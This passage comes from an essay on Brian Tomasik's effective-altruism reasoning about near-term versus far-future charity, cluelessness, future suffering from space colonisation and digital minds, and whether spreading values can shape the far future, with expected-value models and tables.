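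In an essay from January 2014, updated until 2017, Tomasik argued that side effects make astronomical gaps between charities very unlikely. Suppose charity A does 1,000 units of good per dollar on its main measure, and charity B does one. Each also has three side effects, worth 10, 40 and −20 units for A and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 for B. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times as good as B, not 1,000 times. For A to be 10³⁰ times as good, B's effects on the future would have to cancel almost perfectly, and he saw no reason to expect this.

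People and ideas also move between causes. If 5 percent of the people who join a cause later move to a more important one, recruiting for the first is worth about 5 percent as much as recruiting for the second, even if the first does no good directly. Tomasik thought campaigns for better farm conditions might rival vegetarian outreach for similar reasons. Many voters learn from a ballot-measure campaign how farms treat animals, and later activists can cite the resulting law. He suspected that many charities differ in effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and that those in the same field usually differ by less than five. In the 2015 essay, he concluded that far-future charities are not millions of times more effective than near-term ones, and probably not thousands. His later figure of ten million to one does not contradict this, because he deliberately left the long-run effects of near-term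 work out of that model.

He still expected charities that aim at the far future to affect it more favorably than those that don't. It would be a strange coincidence if the best way to help people today were also the best way to make the distant future safe. But there are many more near-term charities, so the best of them may have unusually good side effects.

By these estimates, the Humane Slaughter Association can compete with FRI because a society that regulates slaughter may treat other beings better centuries from now, but sparing a pig a painful death still counts for almost nothing in itself. Flow-through effects can also be harmful, and people with unusual values have more reason to worry about this. Tomasik thought that most people want to spread life even if it increases suffering. Research that makes everyone more effective could therefore help them more than it helps the few who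 put suffering first.

He advised people unsure of the effects of what they do to look for actions that seem good in many scenarios. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* gives philosophical inquiry and institutions that benefit everyone as examples. He thought it plausible that a more cooperative and thoughtful future population would benefit people whatever their values.

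### Why Tomasik kept 40 percent for the present

On balance, Tomasik found the case for far-future work "somewhat stronger" but not certain. He thought the strongest objection might be a gut feeling that, in a world full of suffering animals, abstruse philosophy can't be the best thing to do. He also found the philosophy fun, which made him suspicious of concluding that it was a duty.

He felt the need to give at least 40 percent of his resources to near-term relief such as humane slaughter, and allowed the rest to go to research on the far future, even though he rated that research higher. He described himself as having two utility functions, or sets of goals. Under one, he was willing to maximize expected value over speculative futures, and under the other, he needed to prevent torture-level suffering now. He wrote that images of people and animals in agony had defined his purpose in life,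 and that he felt he had to act on them. He called this need "spiritual", though not in a religious sense.

He had once agreed with other effective altruists that splitting donations is usually irrational, because one cause is generally better and should get all the money. Now he argued that splitting makes sense for someone with two goals. He borrowed the idea from Yudkowsky, who advised people to buy good feelings and good results separately. Shulman had made a similar suggestion for people who want to save lives now. Malaria nets clearly save lives now and are unlikely to make the long run much worse, so they belong in a mix of donations that does well on many moral views.

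Tomasik insisted that this was a matter of values because he thought many people wanted to help someone now and so persuaded themselves that far-future work had a lower expected value. He preferred to admit that the argument was strong and that he would not fully act on it. When emotions conflict with an argument, he wrote, "it's often better to change your values than to change your beliefs". This approach let him keep judging the evidence without needing a particular answer.

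Describing the present as a separate value also let Tomasik avoid a technical objection. Some moral theories give each additional person less weight, so that the vast number of future people can't outweigh everyone else. Shulman noted that on such theories people alive today should also count for little, because so many humans and animals lived before them. Tomasik replied that his impulse was better described as an aversion to risk, since helping an animal now is much more certain than helping one a million years from now.

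Some of his reasons for the division concern beliefs, so values and beliefs are less separate here than he suggested. He wrote that when a crazy-sounding gamble makes people uneasy, there is quite plausibly something wrong with the gamble. He also thought competition from near-term work might keep far-future projects from turning into entertaining speculation. These are reasons to expect better results from supporting both near-term and far-future work, whatever one values. But he did not calculate the 40 percent figure, and someone who felt less need to relieve suffering now could accept all his arguments and choose 5 percent.

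### Not knowing which way the effects run

Later writers returned to the question of direction, which Tomasik had answered by appealing to a tiny edge. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argued for a general version of his conclusion: in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examined the objection that long-run effects may be so hard to predict that near-term effects decide an action's expected value. This unpredictability lowers *m*, so the objection's strength depends on whether *m* falls enough to offset the size of the future.

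Cluelessness is a more serious problem, because it means not knowing even whether an action's total effects are good or bad. Anthony DiGiovanni made the case for it in a series of essays in 2025 and summarized it in June 2026. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, presented the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, people need reason to expect that a wiser version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
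2. If their understanding of the consequences is too vague, they have no reason to expect that it would come out higher, lower or equal.
3. Their understanding of the total consequences of any action is that vague.

If people have no idea of the total effects of their actions, impartial concern for everyone gives them no reason to prefer one action to another. DiGiovanni did not conclude that nothing matters, since honesty and compassion can still guide them.

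This changes the effect of Tomasik's huge numbers. Suppose we can say only that choosing FRI over the Humane Slaughter Association would do something between making a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of the future worse and making the same fraction better. With 10⁴⁸ years of life at stake, the effect lies between 10²⁸ years made worse and 10²⁸ years made better. Counting a billion animals helped by the Humane Slaughter Association would not noticeably shift this range, and a larger future would only widen it.

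Tomasik would say that a best guess, however weak, must favor one side. DiGiovanni replied that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about the total effects of actions are better than chance. Forecasters' success at predicting events a few months away is only weak evidence for these intuitions, which may instead reflect something else, such as which possibilities people find interesting. Tomasik had suspected himself of this bias. People also can't assume that the effects they haven't thought of cancel out, because each newly discovered effect should change their estimate of the others and upset the balance.

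Tomasik's changes of mind about environmentalism and vegetarian outreach give some support to the third step. Each time, new considerations made it unclear whether an effect was good or bad, and the effect of vegetarianism on animals alive now should be easier to judge than effects on the far future.

The weakest point is the threshold in the second step. People choose careers and plan cities without foreseeing most of the consequences, and hardly anyone calls those choices arbitrary. DiGiovanni answered that understanding is too vague when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The test is sensible, but applying it takes the kind of judgment he distrusts, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a given choice fails it.

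He thought that what people should do depends on where they reject the argument. Those who think they need to consider only the effects they have some idea about should probably favor near-term causes. Those who trust their best guesses should try to weigh every strange consideration. Others might accept most of the argument and save their resources until they know more.

Magnus Vinding doubted that people are completely clueless about the long-term effects of their actions, but asked what would follow for reducing suffering if they were. In an essay responding to DiGiovanni's 2025 work, he imagined someone who gives 95 percent weight to a view that counts all consequences equally and 5 percent to one that counts only those that people can realistically assess. If the first view gives no guidance, the second determines what the person should do, despite its small weight. In *A virtue-based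 approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding added a reason that does not depend on consequences. A general who can stop his soldiers from torturing prisoners should do so because a compassionate person would, even if he can't tell what will follow over the next million years.

DiGiovanni's argument has survived much criticism. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced the outcome of a 76-entry essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum that August. Elliott Thornley won by arguing that even people who are unsure of the probabilities can rule out some actions, because choosing randomly between two others would do better on every probability they consider reasonable. Vinding shared second place for proposing that preferences can be justified to a degree, so a single dissenting estimate does not make two actions impossible to compare. The judges, Andreas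 Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds.

Vinding's answer and Tomasik's 40 percent both add a second value where the impartial sum gives an unwelcome result, but they divide effort very differently. Tomasik thought the sum favored the far future, so effort had to be split between that and relief for animals alive now. If people are clueless, the sum favors nothing, so even a slight concern for foreseeable suffering can guide everything they do. Foreseeable suffering can still be centuries away. In one of Vinding's illustrative models, 99 percent of the value that people can expect to influence lies within the next 700 years. That leaves room for work on advanced AI if people can predict its effects, though DiGiovanni doubts that they can.

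## What future civilizations might do to sentient beings

People who prioritize reducing suffering worry about a larger future only if its inhabitants would cause or allow a lot of suffering. When Wiblin asked for examples, Tomasik gave three on 13 December 2011: people might spread wild animals to other planets, simulate them on computers, or run software that suffers as it works. Tomasik's essay on space colonization now has a fourth category for unforeseen developments. He offered these futures to help readers start imagining, without claiming they were the most likely.

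### Wild animals on other planets

Tomasik already counted terraforming and directed panspermia among the dangers in his early wild-animal essay. Both could put animals on planets that now have none. Horta and Rozas expect those animals to live much as animals on Earth do, because resources would be limited there too and natural selection would again favor species that have many young.

The chemist Michael Mautner, whose views Tomasik discussed in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014), thinks people should fill the galaxy with life. He would measure success in kilogram-years, the mass of living things multiplied by how long they exist. He also gives some weight to quality of life, but the basic measure values a ton of starving animals as much as a ton of healthy ones. In 1973 the biologists Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested that aliens might have seeded Earth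 with microbes. They calculated that a rocket travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could reach any part of the galaxy within 100 million years. Their main ethical worry was infecting planets that already had life, rather than the fate of animals that might evolve on empty ones.

A civilization would not have to be very advanced to seed a planet with microbes. The futurist Anders Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, expects this to become practical and affordable very soon, because spacecraft are getting cheaper and the cargo would be microscopic. He thinks the result could be enormous happiness or astronomical suffering. But on Earth, microbes took more than three billion years to evolve into animals, and someone could put a seeded planet to another use in that time. Terraforming would be much harder, but settlers could bring animals with them.

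In 2026 some effective altruists argued that a rich civilization would not do any of this. They imagined a superintelligence that reliably does what people want. People like nature, but for centuries they have turned wild land into farms and cities when they wanted something else more. A superintelligence acting for them would therefore devote most of space to people and their descendants. It would also be trying to produce happiness, whereas nature produces suffering only as a by-product, so the happiness should greatly exceed the suffering in any remaining wilderness.

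This is a good reason to expect wildlife to occupy a small share of a future that humans control. But the argument depends on an explicit assumption that suffering does not matter overwhelmingly more than happiness, and Tomasik would not accept that assumption. A small share of a galaxy could also contain far more animals than Earth does. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people will fill a million planets with wildlife adds, in expectation, another Earth's worth of wild animals.

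A civilization that did not want wilderness might still create animals to use. Horta and Rozas point out that people kill more than 80 billion land vertebrates and about two trillion aquatic ones each year, mostly out of disregard for their interests rather than malice. They expect biotechnology to create new ways of harming animals through the same disregard. Engineers could dull an animal's sense of pain so that farms could treat it in ways that cause other kinds of distress. They might also build sentient organisms from scratch that are so unlike existing animals that nobody would notice their suffering.

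### Animals and other minds inside computers

People might also create animals by simulating them. Tomasik imagined that our descendants might want to explore the forests of the past and give the virtual animals brains realistic enough to suffer when eaten. An ordinary virtual living room might contain insects that get caught in a spider's web or fly into a hot lamp. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn how common intelligent aliens are, and an AI at war might simulate thousands of possible battles.

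Whether simulated animals would feel anything depends on how much detail the simulation needs. A game designer can save computing power by making a background insect look right without simulating its brain, but a biologist studying how brains produce behavior can leave out less detail. Scientific simulations may therefore be more worrying than those made for entertainment, even if there are fewer of them.

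The idea of suffering subroutines came from Shulman. Many programs learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive numerical rewards or penalties, and become more likely to repeat whatever earned rewards. An advanced AI might find such programs useful and run them in vast numbers, and some might come to resemble the processes that produce pain in a brain, even if nobody wanted them to suffer. If their operators were competing for profit or power, anyone who stopped using them out of pity might lose to someone who kept using them. Shulman thought a civilization without such competition could avoid this problem if it cared to.

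People might never notice if subroutines suffered, because subroutines have no faces and make no sound. A penalty in a learning program is only a number that makes an action less likely, and using one is not evidence that the program feels pain. Tomasik thought the question was partly about what people would choose to care about, and that the subroutines might be similar enough to the brain's pain programs that "we consider them to actually suffer". Someone who thinks there is a hidden fact about whether a program feels would want better evidence than similarity.

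Tomasik also thought it plausible that something totally unexpected would cause most future suffering. A new source of power or a discovery in physics could reduce suffering or multiply it. He expected such changes to multiply it, because most people who found a huge new supply of computing power would use it to create more minds. He also saw a hopeful possibility, that scientists might find suffering in ordinary physical processes and learn to remove it without giving up anything else they valued, which most people would presumably agree to do. He gave about a 10 percent chance that, after enough reflection, he would adopt a view of suffering broad enough to make this important.

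### Why digital minds became the larger worry

In March 2013 Tomasik wrote that biological suffering might turn out to be tiny compared with digital suffering. By April 2014 he expected digital minds to dominate the future unless building them proved unexpectedly difficult or the colonizers were extremely attached to biology. His essay on colonization now gives two reasons for this view. Neither appears in the passages he dated between 2011 and March 2013, so he probably added them later.

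A civilization that expanded into space could create more suffering than exists among Earth's wildlife, partly because it could use more energy. Life on Earth can use only the sunlight that reaches the planet, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but solar collectors in space could capture much more. Computers running on just a millionth of the Sun's output would have over 2,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight falling on Earth. They would contain less suffering than Earth's wildlife only if they produced less than about a two-thousandth as much suffering per unit of energy.

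Tomasik also thought terraforming might hardly matter as a long-run risk because of timing. He cited estimates that terraforming a planet would take at least thousands of years, and he expected people to develop human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most. By the time a planet was ready for animals, machines that do not need air or soil would probably be making the decisions. For a similar reason, he doubted that an advanced civilization would send out microbes without also sending spacecraft that could copy themselves.

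These arguments make it likely that computation will eventually far exceed biology, but they do not establish how much of it will be sentient or how bad its experiences will be. With wild animals, Tomasik could cite clutch sizes, death rates and descriptions of injuries. The evolutionary reasons for expecting pain to outweigh pleasure apply to animals but not to engineered minds. When he turned to digital minds, he took on a potentially much larger problem with much less evidence.

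### Tomasik's 70 percent

Tomasik estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. He counted only suffering, and accepted that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too. He also left out any bargain in which colonizers might agree to reduce suffering.

He estimated the figure without a model. For most of the ways colonization might reduce suffering, he looked for an opposite effect and judged which seemed larger. On 24 March 2013 he put the figure at 75 percent, and the essay now gives about 70 percent. That month he also wrote that, if he had to choose immediately, he would press a button to stop humanity's descendants from colonizing the galaxy, other things being equal.

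Tomasik's estimate of a 70 percent chance that colonization would add suffering should carry little weight with anyone who does not share his sense of the possibilities. It also leaves out how much suffering would be added or prevented, so colonization could still reduce suffering in expectation if the good outcomes prevented enough of it. Tomasik thought the amounts probably made the expected outcome worse, because the worst futures could be many times worse than a typical bad one.

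### If extraterrestrials would colonize instead

Humanity's absence would not necessarily leave space empty. Tomasik considered what would follow if other civilizations were less compassionate than humans, and made these assumptions:

- An empty region of space has a value of 0.
- Colonization by people with humane values has a value of −0.5.
- Colonization by extraterrestrials has a value of −1.
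- If humans do not colonize the region, extraterrestrials will do so with probability *P*.
- If humans do colonize it, extraterrestrials do not.

Colonization from Earth then has a value of −0.5, and leaving the region alone has an expected value of −1 × *P*. Colonizing is better if *P* is above 0.5.

But humane values may not control what leaves Earth. Tomasik let *Q* be the probability that a rogue AI or ruthless competition takes over, and gave that outcome a value of −1, the same as extraterrestrial colonization. With *Q* = 0.5, colonization from Earth has an expected value of (−1 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.5) = −0.75. It is better than leaving space alone only if *P* is above 0.75. The threshold changes with *Q* as follows:

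| Chance that humane values lose control (*Q*) | Expected value of colonization from Earth | Extraterrestrials must be at least this likely (*P*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | −0.625 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 75% |
| 0.75 | −0.875 | 87.5% |

Tomasik thought 0.5 was plausibly too low for *Q*. He also thought it hard to be more than 75 percent confident that another civilization would otherwise arrive, since astronomers have found no sign of any.

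He then supposed that a rogue AI might cause a different amount of harm, with value *H*, and assumed that extraterrestrials were as likely as humans to lose control to one. With *Q* still at 0.5, the threshold becomes (*H* − 0.5) ÷ (*H* − 1). If a rogue AI causes no suffering, *H* is 0 and the threshold is 50 percent. If it is ten times as bad as the extraterrestrials, *H* is −10 and the threshold is about 95 percent.

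The assumption about timing favors human colonization. Extraterrestrials might arrive billions of years later, when the expansion of the universe has put more galaxies out of reach. If they could settle only 80 percent as many galaxies as humans could, the threshold would rise from 75 percent to about 94 percent. If they could settle less than 75 percent as many, no probability would be high enough.

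The values of −0.5 and −1 are the weakest part, because Tomasik chose them for the sake of argument. Humans may be more compassionate than an average civilization, partly because they evolved to care for children and to trade. But their descendants would be more likely to simulate creatures like themselves, whose suffering people on Earth would recognize. He thought human colonization might therefore be worse than colonization by an average civilization.

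In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz gathered some reasons for expecting humane values to survive. Paul Christiano had argued that competition rewards patience more than selfishness, since patient altruists would gather resources and cooperate to restrain selfish rivals. Shulman had argued that colonizers who wanted to create happiness would expand only slightly more slowly than those who cared only about expansion. A probe able to build factories around another star would need to carry an AI and perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. An instruction to create happiness after the expansion might add a billionth to that. Tomasik accepted Christiano's reasoning but gave it limited weight. He noted that humane values have only mild control over the world now, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far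 future.

### Cosmic rescue missions

Pearce thought colonizers might relieve suffering that already exists in space. On the *Objections* page of his website, HedWeb, he imagined a "cosmic rescue mission" in which self-replicating robots would spread from star to star to end suffering in alien ecosystems. He estimated that covering a single galaxy would take millions or tens of millions of years, and thought no present society could organize such a project.

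He was unsure whether any beings beyond Earth needed rescuing, since life may have begun here through a very unlikely chain of events. If life has begun elsewhere, he expected it to resemble life on Earth, because only carbon has the right chemistry and the first organisms would probably need liquid water. Multicellular animals would then plausibly evolve pleasure and pain, which are an efficient way to guide behavior in a dangerous world.

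In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, Pearce (2025) concluded that human space travel was unrealistic and that only AI could carry out the rescue missions. Because he believes that digital computers feel nothing, he had to ask how such machines would tell which creatures suffer, and he did not have an answer.

Tomasik liked the idea of rescue missions but did not expect them to outweigh the harm of space colonization. Most alien life is probably no more complex than bacteria or plants, and environmentalists might want to leave the rest alone. Many more planets could support life than already have it, and a capsule of microbes is easier to send than a robot that can rebuild an ecosystem. Even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and humanity were determined to help them all, he expected colonization to increase total suffering, because the colonizers would use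 much more energy than the ecosystems they saved.

That last reply works only if digital minds can suffer. If Pearce is right that they can't, an expanding civilization would affect suffering mostly through the biological life it spread or rescued, and his hope for rescue missions would be much more reasonable. The two men therefore disagree more about whether digital minds can suffer than about how kind future people will be.

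### Leaving the choice to wiser descendants

Some people who were unsure whether space colonization would be good argued that humanity should survive and let later generations decide. Wiser descendants could stop colonizing if they learned it was a mistake, whereas extinction would be final. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Tomasik objected that future people might understand the question better and still choose badly. He thought most people want to promote life, so they would probably keep creating it even if some of it suffered terribly. But he also thought waiting and learning could benefit everyone if people who prioritize reducing suffering received concessions in return.

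Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely agreed with him, although they supported reducing extinction risk. To decide better than people today whether to colonize space, later generations would need good enough values, a better understanding of what colonization involves, and the ability to stop anyone who wanted to do it anyway. Such descendants would probably colonize space fairly humanely. In the worst futures, indifferent or cruel agents are in control, and they would colonize anyway.

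They illustrated this with made-up numbers for the value of colonization:

| Moral view that proves right after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters much more | −100 | −10, or 0 if they choose not to colonize |
| Happiness and suffering both matter | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the choice to stop raises the average value from −3.75 to −1.25, but it does not change the case valued at −100. In a separate model with a 90 percent range for the future's value of −0.9 to 0.9, the option value is estimated at 0.07.

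### The case that human survival helps

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected the future to contain much more deliberate good than deliberate harm, mainly because of what they thought powerful agents would want. They argued that future agents may share the values that people today would reach after long reflection, or may care about things that people today regard as neutral. It would be a strange coincidence if those agents wanted exactly what people today would find terrible. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, for example, does not aim to prevent happiness.

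Tomasik worried mainly about harm that nobody intends. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognized that people built factory farms to get meat, not to make animals suffer, but replied that even a little concern for sentient tools could prevent most of the tools' suffering while keeping most of their productivity. The record of farming makes this less reassuring, because someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong.

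They also expected large numbers of deliberately created happy minds to outweigh the accidental suffering. For people who think happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering, this does not help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accepted that such people might regard colonization of an empty universe as bad, and offered them a different argument based on rough guesses:

- There is a 20 percent chance that people will one day conclude that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally.
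- If so, altruists will spend 25 percent of their resources on improving the condition of what already exists.
- Future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on deliberately harmful ones.
- A given amount of resources can prevent as much suffering as it can create.

Harmful agents would then use 2.5 percent of these resources to create suffering. Altruists would use about 5 percent (0.2 × 0.25) to relieve it, so humanity's survival would prevent twice as much suffering as it caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz called this result an upper bound because there might not be enough existing suffering to use up the altruists' resources.

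The conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 21 to 1, survival creates as much suffering as it relieves, and at 10 to 1 it creates more than twice as much. Someone who expects many well-meaning agents to multiply life, including painful life, has reason to choose a lower ratio. The estimate also counts only suffering that agents create on purpose, so it leaves out Tomasik's main concerns, which were subroutines, scientific simulations and neglected wildlife. His objection therefore seems to me to survive the estimate, though the possibility of relieving existing suffering should make him somewhat less pessimistic.

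Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argued, more practically, that wars and pandemics are far more likely to wreck civilization than to end it, and that the survivors might build dangerous technology in a hostile and hurried world. Preventing such disasters could therefore make the future better, as well as making extinction less likely. They guessed that the benefit from a better future was about half as large as the benefit from avoiding extinction.

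Tomasik had tried a similar calculation in March 2013. He counted bad colonization as −1 and good colonization as +1, so his guess that colonization was 70 percent likely to be bad gave an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. He supposed that nuclear war had a 0.4 percent chance of stopping technological progress forever and a 16 percent chance of doing great damage without stopping it. He put the chance of colonization at 20 percent, and supposed that avoiding a survivable war would make the colonizers 5 percent less cruel. Preventing nuclear war would then do 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 units of harm by making colonization more likely, and 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016 units of good by making it more humane.

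He admitted he had rigged the numbers so that the good and the harm would cancel. He also applied the 20 percent chance of colonization to the good but not to the harm. Applying it to both would cut the harm to 0.00032, making the good five times as large as the harm. A small change in the setup can therefore determine whether someone who shares his values should want to prevent a nuclear war.

Tomasik later became less hopeful about this argument. In a comment that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he wrote that some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, were more likely than he had thought to cause complete extinction rather than just chaos. He no longer supported work on extinction risks other than AI. Gloor also considered such work unpromising for people focused on preventing the worst outcomes, and made the same exception for AI. The exception makes sense because, as Tomasik had noted,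 a rogue AI would probably colonize space too.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz agreed with more of this than their title suggests. They judged targeted work on extinction risks other than AI to be "somewhat unexciting or neutral" for someone with a firm, unusual and strongly suffering-focused view. They thought such a person would plausibly do better to improve the future than to make its existence more likely, as Tomasik also advised.

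## Whether changing people's values can change the far future

An obvious way to improve the future is to change what people want. Tomasik's circle used the term *values spreading* for trying to get more people to hold a given moral view so that it has more influence on the future. Tomasik had been asking activists to do this for wild animals since 2009. In 2013 he argued that it often does more good than preventing human extinction, in an essay titled *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*, which he posted on Felicifia and then moved to his own site. The EA Forum's *Moral advocacy* page dates the essay to 6 April 2013.

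Tomasik illustrated the argument with an imaginary man named Bob, who wants to maximize happiness by filling the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Bob reasons that humans have to survive to build it, so he works to prevent extinction. Tomasik compared this to Yudkowsky's "giant cheesecake fallacy". A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but the future will contain them only if someone in charge wants them. Most people find utilitronium boring or pointless, so Bob's efforts would mostly help bring about a future he hardly values.

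### Why a small following favours persuasion

The model has these quantities:

- *P* is the probability that humans colonize space. Tomasik guessed more than 10 percent, and maybe more than 40.
- *N* is the number of people competing to shape the future, and *U* is the number of them who want utilitronium. *U*/*N* is therefore the share of power on Bob's side. Tomasik guessed that it would be under 10 percent even among rational descendants of humanity.
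- *X*% is the percentage by which Bob could raise *P* by working against extinction.
- *Y*% is the percentage by which he could raise *U* by persuading people.

To Bob, a universe full of utilitronium is worth 1, an empty one 0, and one that other people fill with what they like almost 0. Whether his side has a *U*/*N* chance of controlling everything or gets that share of the resources, the future's expected value to him is *P* × *U*/*N*.

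Raising either factor by 1 percent raises the product by 1 percent, whatever the factor's size. With *P* = 0.4 and *U*/*N* = 0.00001, the product is 0.000004, and a 1 percent rise in either takes it to 0.00000404. Bob should therefore work on whichever factor he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik thought a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percent, since most of the risk is beyond anyone's control and governments will spend billions on it anyway. He thought the same money could plausibly increase the number of utilitronium supporters by 1, 5 or 10 percent.

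Persuasion looks good here because Bob has so few allies. Adding 50 recruits to 5,000 allies is a 1 percent increase, while adding 50,000 to 50 million is an increase of only 0.1 percent.

Tomasik described *X* as the percentage cut in the risk of extinction, but his formula needs the percentage rise in *P*. If extinction is the only thing that could prevent colonization, the two are equal only when *P* is one half. When *P* is 0.1, the bottom of his range, cutting the risk by 0.1 percent raises *P* by 0.9 percent, nearly as much as his lowest figure for persuasion. When *P* is 0.4, the same cut raises *P* by 0.15 percent, and his conclusion is safer.

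The model also assumes that futures run by other people are almost worthless to Bob. Tomasik relaxed this assumption by giving them a small value, *E*. Work against extinction is then worth *X*% × *P* × (*U*/*N* + *E*), because Bob gains something from survival even if his side has no power. Persuasion is still worth *Y*% × *P* × *U*/*N*. The ratio of the value of extinction work to that of persuasion is therefore (*X*/*Y*) × (1 + *E* ÷ (*U*/*N*)).

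In his example, *U*/*N* is 10⁻⁵ and *E* is 10⁻⁴, so the expression in brackets is 1 + 10 = 11. Persuasion is the better choice if its percentage increase in *U* is more than 11 times the other work's percentage increase in *P*. Bob has 5,000 allies among the 500 million people competing. If the other work would raise *P* by 0.1 percent, he must raise *U* by 1.1 percent, or 55 recruits, to match it. Tomasik thought the percentage increase from persuasion could easily be a thousand times larger than the other work's, which would make persuasion about 90 times as valuable.

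The number of recruits Bob needs depends heavily on *E*:

| Value to Bob of a future that others control (*E*) | Recruits needed to match a 0.1 percent rise in *P* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 55 |
| 10⁻³ | about 500 |
| 10⁻² | about 5,000 |

In the last case he would have to double his movement. The argument is therefore strong for people who think nearly all futures fall far short of the best one, but weak for people who would be fairly content with what others build. It applies to any unusual goal that its supporters could pursue on a vast scale. Tomasik's other examples included mathematical knowledge, quantity of life, and simulated converts to Christianity. A related idea has since become prominent among people who do not share his ethics. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of a future as a product of several factors and argues that a very good future is fragile.

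### What changes for someone who wants less suffering

Tomasik told the Felicifia thread that he was "not actually out to sell the idea" of utilitronium and cared more about preventing awful experiences. Using his own values changes the calculation more than his essay suggests. He values an empty universe at 0 and a colonized one probably at less than 0, so raising *P* is probably harmful, and persuasion is better whatever the percentages are.

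A suffering reducer has to compare persuasion with other ways of making a colonized future less bad. Suppose suffering reducers can prevent a fraction of the suffering caused by colonization equal to their share of power. If their share is 10⁻⁵, increasing their number by 1 percent prevents an extra ten-millionth of the suffering. A safeguard that led everyone else to cause 0.1 percent less suffering would prevent 10,000 times as much. Bob needs more allies because only they would build utilitronium, but a suffering reducer can gain a lot from a slight change in what the majority does. Having few allies is therefore a reason for suffering reducers to try to influence the majority.

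In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, written in 2017 for his website about choosing between causes, Baumann argued that a minority could achieve more than its share of power suggests because some suffering is easy to prevent. Most people care little about farm animals, yet societies have passed basic welfare laws and require slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them, which he thought prevents a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise happen. Like Brauner and Grosse-Holz, he thought a little concern could do the same for the suffering that future economies cause by accident. But that concern would have to extend to every being that can suffer, since people's love for dogs, for example, does not help pigs.

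If Baumann is right, suffering reducers might do better to spread mild concern for all sentient beings among many people than to recruit a few who fully accept suffering-focused ethics. People in Tomasik's circle wanted both and seldom had to choose. Mild concern is easier to spread, but it would not stop people from colonizing space.

Arepo, the Felicifia member who had doubted that a wild-animal lobby would catch on, suggested comparing extinction work with anything that improves life for those who survive, even a habit that spreads by imitation, such as holding a door open for a stranger. Tomasik could not think of an indirect method that would beat direct advocacy for something as unpopular as utilitronium. For reducing suffering, however, Arepo's category also includes laws, treaties and machine design.

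### Whether today's recruits will matter later

The model's most important assumption is in a footnote. Tomasik explained there that *U*/*N* means the fraction of supporters in the far future, whereas an advocate can only recruit people now. The far-future fraction might rise without any help, or an increase achieved now might fade. He thought, without data to support it, that values were permanently changeable "in some measure", so advocates could expect to shift the later fraction by at least a few percent.

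Value drift is the gradual change of goals over time, in a person, an institution or a civilization. In 2018, Anthis gave the example that people in the year 500 would be appalled by modern Western tolerance of homosexuality and gluttony. Tomasik thought ethics changes much as fashion and music do. In his view, organisms have to become more intelligent because they all have to cope with the same real world, but he saw no similar pressure toward the things he cared about. This is a good reply to people who expect their descendants to discover the right values unaided, but it also makes it hard to expect those descendants to keep any values he might persuade people to adopt.

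Tomasik accepted that drift or evolution would very likely erase his values. He relied on the chance that, within a few centuries, a singleton (a single ruling power) would fix its goals permanently, an outcome called value lock-in. He added that lock-in would not require a single ruler, because if regions of space were too far apart to conquer one another, each could preserve its own goals.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a lock-in, and half of the extra support won today lasts until then. A 1 percent increase in supporters now would be worth as much as a 0.1 percent increase that is certain to be locked in, so Bob would need 550 recruits instead of 55. Preventing extinction needs no such correction, although humanity could still die out later from another cause.

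Tomasik argued in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that agents who care about outcomes have strong reasons to keep their goals from drifting, but that doing so in a complicated and chaotic system seems very difficult. He also pointed out that even if a civilization succeeds, the goals it preserves may be far from those of people alive today.

The research organisation Forethought is more confident that lock-in is possible. Its paper *AGI and Lock-in* argues that early societies could preserve information only by passing it from one generation to the next, which introduced errors each time. Writing helped, but it records only a little of what a person knows. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could preserve entire minds and ask them what they think of later decisions. Institutions built this way might be extremely stable whatever values they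 served. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this to answer the objection that the effects of everything except preventing catastrophe will fade over time. It argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might all become fixed this century, and would then shape civilization indefinitely.

If advanced AI permanently locks in goals within a century or two, concern for animals has to last only until then to matter in the far future. Without a lock-in, it would have to survive millions of years of changing values. But the date of the lock-in also determines who needs to share this concern. Five sympathizers among 500 people who choose a machine's goals are 1 percent of those with power, while 5,000 sympathizers in a public of 500 million might have no power.

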